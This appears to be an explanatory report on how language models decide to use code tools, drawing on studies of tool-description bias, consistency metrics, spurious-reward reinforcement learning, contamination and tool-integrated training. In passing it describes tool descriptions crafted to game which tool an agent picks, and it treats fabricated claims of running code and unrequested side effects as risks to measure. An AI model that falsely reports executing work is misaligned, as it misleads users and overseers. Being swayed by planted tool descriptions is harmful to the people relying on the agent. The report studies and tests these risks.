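Changing the language of a task can raise or lower the number of tool calls, depending on the model. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks involving apps such as email and calendars into ten languages. On average, GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls than in English (41% more in Hindi), while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 made slightly fewer. The extra calls don't seem to explain GPT-5.4's lower success, since they rose no more on the tasks where it lost accuracy than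 on the others. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 35% of Claude's loss of success to the machine translation itself.

The language of tool descriptions can also affect how well agents perform. In *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, the average success rate fell from 68% with English descriptions to 55% with descriptions in five languages. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that agents read up to about twice as many tokens in languages with little training data as in English. These tests don't isolate a code interpreter, so a company with Spanish-speaking staff still has to run its own.

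Whether the data arrives in a file can matter more than any of this. Cheng and colleagues tested models on questions about documents totaling roughly 100,000 tokens. The models had access to a computer whether the documents were in the prompt or in files. Moving the documents from the prompt into files raised the average score from 35.6% to 49.6%. Almost all the gain came from Claude, which rose from 11.9% to 61.8%, and DeepSeek, which rose from 16.8% to 63.8%. The other five models gained 0.2 points on average.

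Claude can read pasted documents, since it scored 60.5% with them in the prompt and no computer. With the computer, it probably ran short of space, because Cheng and colleagues capped each of those attempts at about 131,000 tokens and the documents used most of that. A finance test with 40 pasted invoices wouldn't run into this limit, but one with 5,000 might.

### Tool names, descriptions and rivals

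Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested how models choose between tools that do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times, with a different tool at the top of the list each time. They measured bias as

```
bias = ½ × Σ | share of choices going to tool i − 1/5 |
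```

The bias score is the share of choices that would have to move for all five tools to get equal use. It is 0 if the model spreads its choices evenly and 0.8 if it always picks the same tool. Across seven models, bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bias towards particular positions in the list ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. Models without a strong bias towards one tool tended to choose by position instead.

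Blankenstein and colleagues then changed what the models could read about the tools. Replacing the descriptions and parameter details with random text changed 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description changed 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools changed 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects. These figures are averages over the ten groups, and the effect of the same edit varied widely between groups.

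Tool descriptions that make sense can also have this effect. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered GPT-4.1 two copies of the same tool. One copy's description ended by saying that it was the most effective function for the purpose and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 correctly used that copy in 78.3% of cases and the plain one in 10.5%. With identical descriptions, it used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The share of requests it handled correctly with at least one copy stayed near 80%, so an accuracy test would not have shown the change.

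Poor tool descriptions are also common in practice. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examines tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside services. In a controlled test, descriptions that poorly explained what a tool does shifted tool selection by 11.6%, and inaccurate descriptions shifted it by 8.8%.

These experiments mostly show which tool a model picks once a tool fits the request. The company often wants to know whether the model calls the interpreter at all, and the jump in Phi-4's call rate with a new description is more direct evidence on that. But tool choice still matters, because real products rarely offer Python alone. If the finance assistant also has a database query tool, moving that tool above the interpreter could lower the code-use rate even with the interpreter unchanged.

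Renaming a tool is an easy way to test whether its name affects how often a model uses it. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for satellite-image analysis, replaces only the first word of each tool's name with a near-synonym, so that `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. The same can be done to a code tool without changing its function, description or parameters. If the model uses `execute_python` much less than `run_python`, it is responding to the familiar name.

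### Reasoning effort and model version

According to Anthropic, Claude's effort setting affects its tool calls, and lower effort also means briefer thinking and fewer checks. With thinking switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 is less likely to use tools. That may be when tools would help most, as with the multiplications described earlier.

New versions can use tools more or less often than their predecessors. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as readier to use tools than Sonnet 4.6, while its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes Opus 4.7 as calling tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasoning more. Neither description includes a rate of tool use.

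An upgrade can also break the test. Anthropic calls the move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 "mostly drop-in", but Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer forces a tool call. The "always" condition then has to rely on an instruction to call the tool, and the company running the test must check the logs to see whether the model followed it.

### What a 90% rate can hide

Suppose the company runs 100 tasks eight times each and finds code in 90% of the runs. That average could come from a model that has a 90% chance of writing code on every task, or from one that always writes code on 90 of the tasks and never on the other 10.

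| | 90% chance on every task | Always on 90 tasks, never on 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average code-use rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks with code in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks with code in no run | almost none | 10% |
| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. With the first model, any user may occasionally get prose, and asking again will usually produce code. With the second, asking again never helps, but the company can examine the ten tasks that get prose and may find that they all involve dates. A single run per task can't show which kind of model is being tested. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) reports that o4-mini in ChatGPT ran code in 20 of 30 cases of one task type, a result that fits either pattern or a mixture of the two.

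The consistency score in the table adapts a formula that Rabanser and colleagues use for success and failure:

```
consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

Here p is the share of a task's runs that contain code. A task scores 1 if all or none of its runs contain code, and 0 if they split evenly. Using few runs inflates the score. A model that writes code at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.5 with two runs per task and 0.125 with eight.

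Averages also hide changes between set-ups. In the multilingual test, Caciolai and colleagues compared the mix of tools used in English and in other languages on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). Claude's difference was 0.010 with all tasks pooled and 0.087 when they compared task by task. The pooled figure was smaller because opposite shifts on different tasks cancelled out. Some of the larger figure is noise, since a few calls on one task will rarely give the same mix twice.

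*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran 19 office-style tasks ten times each on six models and compared the order of their tool calls. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences, similarity averaged 0.87 overall, 0.84 on calculation tasks and 0.79 on deliberately vague requests. When similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower.

Yagubyan suggests using similarity between runs as a sign of reliability when there is no answer key. That goes a little too far, because the scoring counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool, so runs that vary in their tools will fail more often, whatever they tell the user. The measure is also of little use for an assistant whose only tool is Python. Two runs that each call it once get a perfect 1.00, even if one program includes the unpaid invoices and the other leaves them out. For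 code, the company should compare the final figures, although a model can produce the same wrong figure eight times.

### An acceptance table

The company now has to decide which results are good enough. Accuracy should be judged against the better of the two fixed policies, never using code and always using it, because the company could adopt either one instead. If letting the model decide is cheaper than the best fixed policy, the loss in accuracy that the company can accept is

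```
acceptable loss = saving per task / cost of an error
```

If letting the model decide saves two cents a task and a wrongly sorted complaint costs 40 cents to fix, the company can accept an error rate up to 5 percentage points higher (0.02/0.40). If a wrong ledger total costs $500, it can accept an increase of only 0.004 points. No affordable test can detect a difference that small, so it is sensible to use the fixed policy unless the model's own choices do at least as well. When letting the model decide costs more, the same formula gives the minimum reduction in errors needed to justify the extra cost.

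A threshold is useful only if the test can detect a breach. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks will detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. A comparison on 45 tasks would miss even a 12-point difference half the time.

The following table uses example figures for the finance company. "No loss" means the model's own choices score at least as well as the best fixed policy.

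| Domain | Accuracy against best fixed policy | Consistency over eight runs | Cost per task | Unsupported claims | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rates and short sums | No loss | Same figure every time on 95% of tasks | Up to 5 cents | Below 1% | None |
| Totals from ledger files | No loss | Same figure every time on 99% of tasks | Up to 50 cents | Below 0.4% | None, and source files unchanged |
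| Sorting complaints | Up to 5 points lower | Same label in seven runs on 90% of tasks | Up to 2 cents | Below 1% | None |
| Questions about accounting rules | No loss | Same conclusion every time on 95% of tasks | Up to 5 cents | Below 1% | None |

Each domain needs its own row because a good average can hide poor results in one domain. If a company had equal numbers of mathematics and biomedicine tasks, GPT-5's 10-point gain in mathematics would outweigh its 7-point loss in biomedicine, but the company's medical staff would still get worse answers. Accounting rules may resemble biomedicine more than mathematics, so "never" could be the best policy in that row.

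Token use also needs to be compared by domain. Cheng and colleagues report that the computer cut token use to between 50% and 84% of its previous level for the four models they measured. But the saving came entirely from long documents. Over the other five domains combined, token use rose by 1.2 to 5.9 times.

For unsupported claims, including fabricated execution, the threshold can be based on the cost of checking. If checking an answer takes $2 of staff time and a false claim to have reconciled the ledger costs $500, checking every answer saves money once more than 0.4% of answers (2/500) contain such a claim. Supporting a 0.4% limit would take about 750 independent runs without a false claim. The other rows use a 1% limit, which takes about 300 such runs. A company that can't afford the test should check every ledger answer.

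Side effects are changes that nobody asked for, such as an edited source file, an email or an upload of company data. To score them, Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often violations happen by their severity, from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, and subtract the result from 1. A model that deletes a ledger in 1% of runs would score 0.99, higher than the 0.975 for a model that leaves a stray temporary file in 10% of runs. Most companies would much prefer the second model. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average, because averaging hides rare disasters. They treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

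Testing alone can't establish such a limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 runs without such a failure. The company can instead give the sandbox a read-only copy of the ledger and no internet access. A bad program can then still produce a wrong total, but it can't damage the original ledger.

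### When to retest

The company should retest after any change to the model, system prompt, list of tools, harness or effort setting, and for each new language or kind of task. Some of these changes happen without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually large variation in DeepSeek's choices, which disappeared when they repeated the experiment. They had used a general model name that always points to the latest version, and the vendor had replaced the model between runs. The company should request a dated version wherever the vendor offers one.

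Full retests won't always be practical, since Liu and Han note that popular harnesses release more than two updates a day. A small weekly test can help if it uses tasks on which the model's behaviour is very steady. For example, if fresh runs on 50 tasks have shown a code-use rate of 99% and nothing has changed, four or more of the 50 answers will lack code only about once in 600 weeks. That many is therefore a good reason to run the full set again, starting with the domain where errors do the most harm.

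## Tracing the habit to pretraining data

The finance company's tests show how often a model writes code, but not where the habit came from. Models that write code they can't run are easier to study. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, although its prompt didn't mention code.

One problem was to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a program that applied the distance formula, added the line "output: 10.816653826391969", and gave the correct answer, 3√13. The model predicted those digits as text, and they are right to 14 decimal places.

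*Spurious Rewards* reports two clues to the habit's origin. The model still solved familiar problems when the researchers changed the numbers, but in several examples it stopped writing code when they retold the problem as a different story. The researchers suspect that the model's pretraining data included many mathematics solutions worked out in Python, but they couldn't inspect the data to check.

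### Random rewards and more code

The researchers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes answers more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The researchers tried the usual reward for correct answers and other rewards that carried less information, or none. The table shows how much each reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4%.

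| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Code use rose too. Under most of these rewards, the share of answers containing the word "python" reached about 90% within 15 training steps. With the coin toss, it rose more slowly but peaked at 95.6%. With correct rewards, it rose sharply and then fell. After 150 steps with correct rewards, 237 of the 500 answers contained code, down from 325 at the start. With the coin toss, 410 did.

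Most of the answers were right, both among those the coin toss rewarded and among those it penalised. The two effects should cancel, so rewarding right answers probably doesn't explain why the coin toss worked.

The paper's counts show that the coin-toss gain came from problems where the model switched from text to code. By step 150 it had switched on 142 problems, and the number it got right among them had risen from 34 to 98. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after, the number fell from 164 to 155, so its code hadn't become more accurate.

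### How clipping could strengthen a habit

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of the coin toss to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops the model from changing too much at once. After the model writes a batch of answers, the algorithm updates the weights several times before collecting new ones. For each token it tracks

```
ratio = current probability / probability when the model wrote the answer
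```

The limits in these experiments were 0.8 and 1.2. With random rewards, clipping then works as follows:

1. While the ratio is between the limits, rewarded answers push a token's probability up and penalised answers push it down. These pushes cancel on average.
2. If the ratio goes above 1.2, clipping blocks the upward pushes. Only the downward ones remain, so the probability tends to come back down.
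3. If the ratio goes below 0.8, clipping blocks the downward pushes, and the probability tends to come back up.
4. No probability can exceed 1, so a token that is already very likely never reaches the upper limit. It gets help when it falls but no resistance when it rises.

The paper illustrates this with two tokens:

| Starting probability | Net push up below | Net push down above |
| --- | --- | --- |
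| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02, which is impossible |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

Over many batches, tokens that are already likely should therefore tend to become even more likely. If those tokens start a Python program, the model will write more Python, even though the rewards contain no information about code or correctness.

This explanation has a gap. Only tokens with a probability above about 83% (1/1.2) can't reach the upper limit, so clipping should favour code most on problems where the model was already almost certain to write it. The code rate has little room to rise on those problems. The effect could spread to other problems because all the answers depend on the same weights, but the paper doesn't isolate that step.

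The experiments without clipping are also hard to interpret. When the researchers removed clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably. But two of the three ways they removed it also cut the number of weight updates to an eighth. The third gave erratic results, and some of its runs still reached high accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They trained the same model with similar settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. I find this calculation less convincing than the training runs, because random updates cancel over time while small updates in one direction add up.

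Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most answers right. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved under random rewards. This helps explain why the training does little harm to some models, but not why any of them improve.

### Does the code make the answers better?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they used only text. (One table in *Spurious Rewards* gives 35.0% for text, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Other models had very different habits, and some did worse with code.

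| Model | Answers with code | Correct with code | Correct in text | Overall accuracy, normal → forced Python opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% → 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% → 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% → 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% → 7.8% |
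| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% → 15.2% |

A model might write code on the problems it finds easier, so to test whether code itself helped, the researchers made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose by 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2 points for a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, but fell sharply for Llama.

This is weaker evidence that code helps than it seems. The researchers also put a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler in front of each problem, and that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 68.8%, more than the Python sentence did. The model evidently did badly with its default prompt, so many kinds of change might have helped. The Python sentence also almost halved the accuracy of the general model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, so the sentence could add little code and must have changed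 something else as well.

Training the habit directly is a better test. When rewarded only for answers containing "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in over 99% of its answers within 20 training steps. Its accuracy rose at least as much as it had with the Python sentence. Most other models gained little accuracy.

The researchers also did the reverse, adding a condition that answers containing "python" got no reward. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But rewarding wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, with smaller gains on harder tests, and rewarding correct answers still worked. Code therefore seems to account for part of the improvement, but the model can also improve without it. Rewarding answers that avoided long repetitions also raised its accuracy.

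Rewards unrelated to correctness mostly failed to improve accuracy in Llama and OLMo models (OLMo is a family whose developers publish its training data). The Llama Instruct models and OLMo2-7B never wrote code on these problems, so training had no coding habit to strengthen. OLMo2-7B-SFT did write code, but doing so hurt its accuracy. Rewards for boxed or wrong answers lowered its accuracy further, but when the researchers also ruled out Python, the same rewards raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

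Reinforcement learning can also weaken the habit, as it did in Qwen2.5-7B. This model's text answers were much more accurate than its code, and training with correct rewards made it write less code. Across the rewards that changed its approach, 93.9% of its accuracy gain came from problems on which it switched from code to text. In both this model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training promoted whichever approach worked better, so a developer who saw only Qwen2.5-Math-7B's early training might wrongly conclude that this kind of training always promotes code.

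### Had Qwen already seen the problems?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation for the gains from random rewards. They argue that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data and that the training only helped the model recall the answers.

In the main test, a model was given the first 60% of a problem and asked to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, the general Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. That would be very hard to do without having seen the problem.

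Given the first 60% of each question in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of them. It did no better on the 2025 AIME problems, where *Spurious Rewards* also found that most of the gains from spurious rewards disappeared.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions that the model couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on expressions with five or ten steps. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement. But the experiment also changed the task and the reward. The problems were long decimal calculations, unlike those in MATH-500, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers because exact ones were so rare.

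They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's low starting accuracy on MATH-500 was partly due to the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. Before training, the model scored about as well without the template as it did after training with it. This fits the result with the Latin filler and suggests that much of the apparent gain was the model recovering from an unsuitable prompt.

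Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As training with wrong answers continued, Qwen became more confident in the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became less confident in the answers and also worse at predicting the text. By copying activations from the trained model into the original one, Yan and colleagues traced the recall mainly to layers 18 to 20. Adjusting particular neurons there made the effect stronger or weaker. However, they treated every problem that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

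But leaked problems can't explain every gain from random rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found no sign of leakage in a set of puzzles that define new mathematical operations. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised the scores further, to 82.4% and 76.0%. On most of the logic tasks that were hard for the models, random rewards didn't help.

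The most direct evidence that earlier training matters comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model. One was from the end of general pretraining, and the other was from soon after the developers began adding data focused on particular tasks. Both versions then trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, and were tested on newly generated arithmetic problems.

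When both versions trained on answers written by the later one, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later version gained 13.7. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 57.0%. Because the answers were identical, the difference can't be due to how many correct answers happened to earn rewards. It must come from what the models had already learned. Most runs fell far short of the best one, so these results don't show that random rewards are a reliable way to train a model.

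*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as still open. I think that leaked problems and a poor prompt explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500, and that random rewards can also strengthen useful skills a model already has.

### What this means for the code rate

The dispute is mostly about accuracy. Even if the model recalled every answer, it wrote Python 65% of the time before the extra training and over 90% afterwards. Recall may also explain some of the code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Qwen solved a problem after seeing only part of it, the answer sometimes included valid Python that was never run. They suggest that the pretraining data contained the problems with detailed solutions. If some of those solutions were in Python, the model could have learned the code along with the answers.

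Because of the contamination, the 65% code-use rate describes problems that the model had often seen before. Its rate on new problems could be much lower, since it sometimes stopped writing code when a problem had an unfamiliar story. The higher accuracy of its code answers may also come from better recall on those problems rather than from any advantage of code.

### Models with known training data

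The obvious way to settle where a habit comes from is to train a model on data that the researchers chose themselves. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, did this with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. All the models discussed in detail here read general mathematical text and code, plus a mixture of three sets of worked solutions:

| Dataset | Problems with solutions | Form of the solutions |
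| --- | --- | --- |
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python, written by GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code, written by Mixtral |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary text, written by Llama 3.1 |

Each dataset has a distinct format, so Zhao and colleagues could tell which one an answer resembled. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on school-level word problems, rewarding only correct answers.

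A 150-million-parameter model that had learned from all three sets switched to writing almost every answer in TinyGSM's Python format within the first epoch (one pass through the training problems). Its accuracy rose the most at the same time.

Another small model's pretraining data included TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, 28% of its answers used the TinyGSM format and 62% used the OpenMathInstruct1 format. It also switched to the TinyGSM format within an epoch of reinforcement learning. Because both formats use code, this result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning favors code over text.

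A simplified model of reinforcement learning shows how a minority format can win. If accuracy stays constant within each format, each update changes the odds roughly like this:

```
new odds of A against B = old odds × exp( step size × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) )
```

The more accurate format eventually dominates, and its starting share affects only how long that takes. This fits both the model that began with 28% TinyGSM and the general Qwen2.5-7B, which moved from code to text, its more accurate format.

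But Zhao and colleagues found a clear exception. When they doubled the rival data from four passes to eight, the new model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Reinforcement learning nevertheless made it switch to the rival format. Its overall accuracy dropped during the switch and ended below the four-pass model's. They call this a failure of the training and don't identify the cause. So neither a format's initial share nor its initial accuracy reliably predicts whether it will take over.

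Model size also affected which format the model ended up using. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same three datasets as the first small model ended up using ordinary text, even though text had been its least common format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM's Python. It still finished with higher accuracy than the small model. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in text, while the small model depended on the simpler structure of TinyGSM's code.

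A format's accuracy can change a lot during training, which may be why the simple formula fails here. In the counts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code answers were far more accurate than text answers before training with correct rewards. After 150 steps, about 82% of text answers were correct, compared with 74% of code answers. The text and code answers were to different problems, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the fall in the model's code use.

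How completely one format took over also depended on a penalty that developers often include in training to keep a model from moving too far from the original. With a penalty ten times stronger, the small model kept writing some answers in ordinary text and was about as accurate overall. Small details of style could also become more uniform. A model that had been trained only on TinyGSM gradually settled on one kind of quotation mark for the comments that describe its functions.

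These models are tiny by current standards and were trained almost entirely on mathematics, so the same habits may not win out in a large general model. The experiments still show that pretraining data can give a model a coding habit, and that later training can strengthen or replace it.

### What a developer can infer about a closed model

Companies such as the finance firm rarely know what their model read in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues warn that undisclosed data has already led researchers to wrong conclusions about what reinforcement learning does, citing Qwen as a prominent example. A high code-use rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause in a closed model, because the habit could come from code in the pretraining data, from later training examples, or from reinforcement learning with a working interpreter. Code written when no interpreter is available doesn't rule out the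 last explanation, since a model trained with an interpreter might keep writing code without one.

The company can still check whether a good result on a public benchmark might come from memory. The test from *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives a model the start of each problem and counts how often it completes the rest exactly. This requires no access to training data, only a model that will continue a fragment. Some endings are easy to guess, so the result is more informative if the company also tests shorter fragments and a second set of problems newer than the model. Llama 3.1 8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 80% of each, but only 3.8% when given the first 60%. Many exact completions are strong evidence that the model has seen the problems. Few exact completions are much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a chat model may respond to the fragment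 instead of finishing it.

To test for the code habit, the company can take questions from its own records and change the story but keep the calculation. The growth question could become one about a warehouse's stock or a town's population. If the model writes code for sales but not for stock, the habit depends on familiar wording, and a rate measured on sales questions won't predict how often the model writes code for other questions. Retesting matters even when the company switches between model sizes from the same vendor, since two of Zhao and colleagues' models learned from the same data and ended up with opposite habits.

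## Tracing the habit to reinforcement learning

The Qwen models in the last section couldn't run the code they wrote, so writing code could improve their answers only by organising their text. OpenAI and several research groups now train models with a working interpreter, which lets the models use a program's output in their final answers. If using the output makes the answers right more often, the models earn more reward for writing code.

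### One training step

A training step works much as it did in *Spurious Rewards*. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, say 16, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. But the harness now runs any code as the model writes it, so the model can use the output in the rest of its answer.

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) leaves the interpreter's output out of the weight update so that the model doesn't memorise what particular programs print.

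Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers use code and 3 of those are right, while 12 use only text and 3 of those are right. The average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, so the advantages are:

```
right answer:  1 − 0.375 = +0.625
wrong answer:  0 − 0.375 = −0.375

code:  3 × 0.625 − 1 × 0.375 = +1.5
text:  3 × 0.625 − 9 × 0.375 = −1.5
```

Code and text produced three right answers each, but text also produced nine wrong ones. The update therefore makes code more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the model uses code. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes 1.5 to about 3.1 but doesn't change the direction of the update.

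For any group, the total for the code answers works out to

```
(code answers × text answers / all answers) × (accuracy of code − accuracy of text)
```

| Code answers | Text answers | Total for code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, of which 3 right | 12, of which 3 right | +1.5 |
| 4, all wrong | 12, of which 3 right | −0.75 |
| None | 16, of which 4 right | 0 |
| 16, of which 12 right | None | 0 |
| 4, all right | 12, all right | 0 |

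If the model's first programs crash, training pushes it away from code, even when better programs would have helped. The model also can't learn from a group of answers whether code or text works better if they all use the same one, so it can get stuck always writing code or never writing it.

The formula is a simplification. Training also changes how well the model writes programs, and a single group with only four code answers can easily push the model in the wrong direction by chance. Over thousands of problems, most of those errors cancel out.

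### When every answer is right

In the last row of the table, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. Four of the answers ran a program they didn't need, and nothing in the update discourages that.

Some training methods discard such groups. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) drops any problem that the model gets right more than 80% or less than 20% of the time. The model then learns nothing from easy problems about whether to use code. But a preference for code learned on hard problems can carry over to easy ones, because the same weights produce all the model's answers. That would help explain why Zeng and colleagues saw tool calls triple during training with an outcome-only reward.

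A small extra reward can destabilize training. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, gave correct answers a bonus for starting their code early. When every answer in a group was correct, the rewards differed only in this bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled those differences up to the size of the main reward. About half of these correct answers got a negative advantage only because their code came later than average, and training became unstable.

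Training can also teach a model to make needless tool calls in response to an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with web search and Python on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. They added to every factual question a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index. When they later put the tag on school-level maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a reward for correct answers would have done little to stop the searches.

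Tags that suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect. Python use on factual questions rose by at most 5.2 points, and rose about as much in models trained without the tags. Yang and colleagues think these false associations form only with tools a model has learned to use well. Their model improved a lot on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the maths. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only two kinds of task.

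### ZeroTIR: no examples, only rewards

*Agent RL Scaling Law*, from May 2025, tests whether a model can learn the habit from rewards alone. Its method, ZeroTIR, starts with a Qwen2.5 model that has only been pretrained. The researchers gave the model maths problems, an interpreter and a reward for correct answers, but no examples of tool use.

After training, 89% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers contained code. The model averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, compared with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, which another group had trained to reason only in text.

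That 13-point gap is a poor measure of what the interpreter added. Li, Zou and Liu list SimpleRL-Zero as built on Qwen2.5-Math, a different starting model. The gap also comes mostly from 11 of the 60 AIME problems. The paper contains better comparisons, which use the same algorithm and training problems and average over seven tests:

| Training | Calls allowed in the test | Code blocks per answer | Average score |
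| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 0 | 0 | 18.9% |
| Text only (ZeroTIR's own run) | 4 | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| With an interpreter | 20 | 3.49 | 31.0% |

By this measure, training with an interpreter added 8 to 12 points. The model in the middle row was offered an interpreter at test time but still didn't write much code. All the gain came from competition problems. On MATH-500, the two text-trained models scored 82.2% and 80.6%, and the model trained with an interpreter scored 80.2%. The gain was smaller for models with 32 billion parameters. The best interpreter run averaged 39.3% and a text-only model averaged 35.9%, though the two trained on different problems.

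Code use fell at the start of training and then climbed well above its initial level. The paper attributes the dip to early trouble with writing code. This fits the formula above, because the model learns to avoid programs while most of them fail and to use them more once enough of them work.

*Spurious Rewards* found that the general Qwen2.5-7B learned to write less code when rewarded for correct answers, because it had no interpreter and its text answers were more accurate. ZeroTIR appears to have started from the same model but ended up with more code. Whether the code runs can therefore determine whether this kind of reward leads a model to write more code or less.

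The paper calls the joint rise in training steps, code use and accuracy a "scaling law" but gives no formula for it. Quantities that all rise during training will be correlated even if none of them causes another, so the comparisons in the table are better evidence that code helped.

More than 90% of correct answers that used code ran it only once, even when the model could have made more calls. That fits the average of 3.49 code blocks per answer only if wrong answers contained many more. Zhang, He and colleagues, who developed a competing method called ASTER, say that training with ZeroTIR or ReTool (described below) often leads to "interaction collapse" and fails to make full use of code.

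### How spontaneous was it?

ZeroTIR's authors describe its code use as spontaneous. To judge that, we need to know what the harness and the prompt contributed.

The harness detects the marker that opens a Python block in ordinary formatted text, lets the model finish the block, then runs the code and adds the output. These stop tokens make the habit much easier to learn, because the model can trigger the interpreter by presenting Python as people normally do in a tutorial, without having to discover a special format for tool calls. A model that writes code merely to set out its working, as Qwen2.5-Math did, would get real output without deciding to use a tool. The stop tokens can't make a model start a program, though, because they take effect only after it has begun one.

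The harness also notifies the model when it has used up its calls and can no longer use the tool, so any answer that reaches the limit contains a plain statement that a tool exists.

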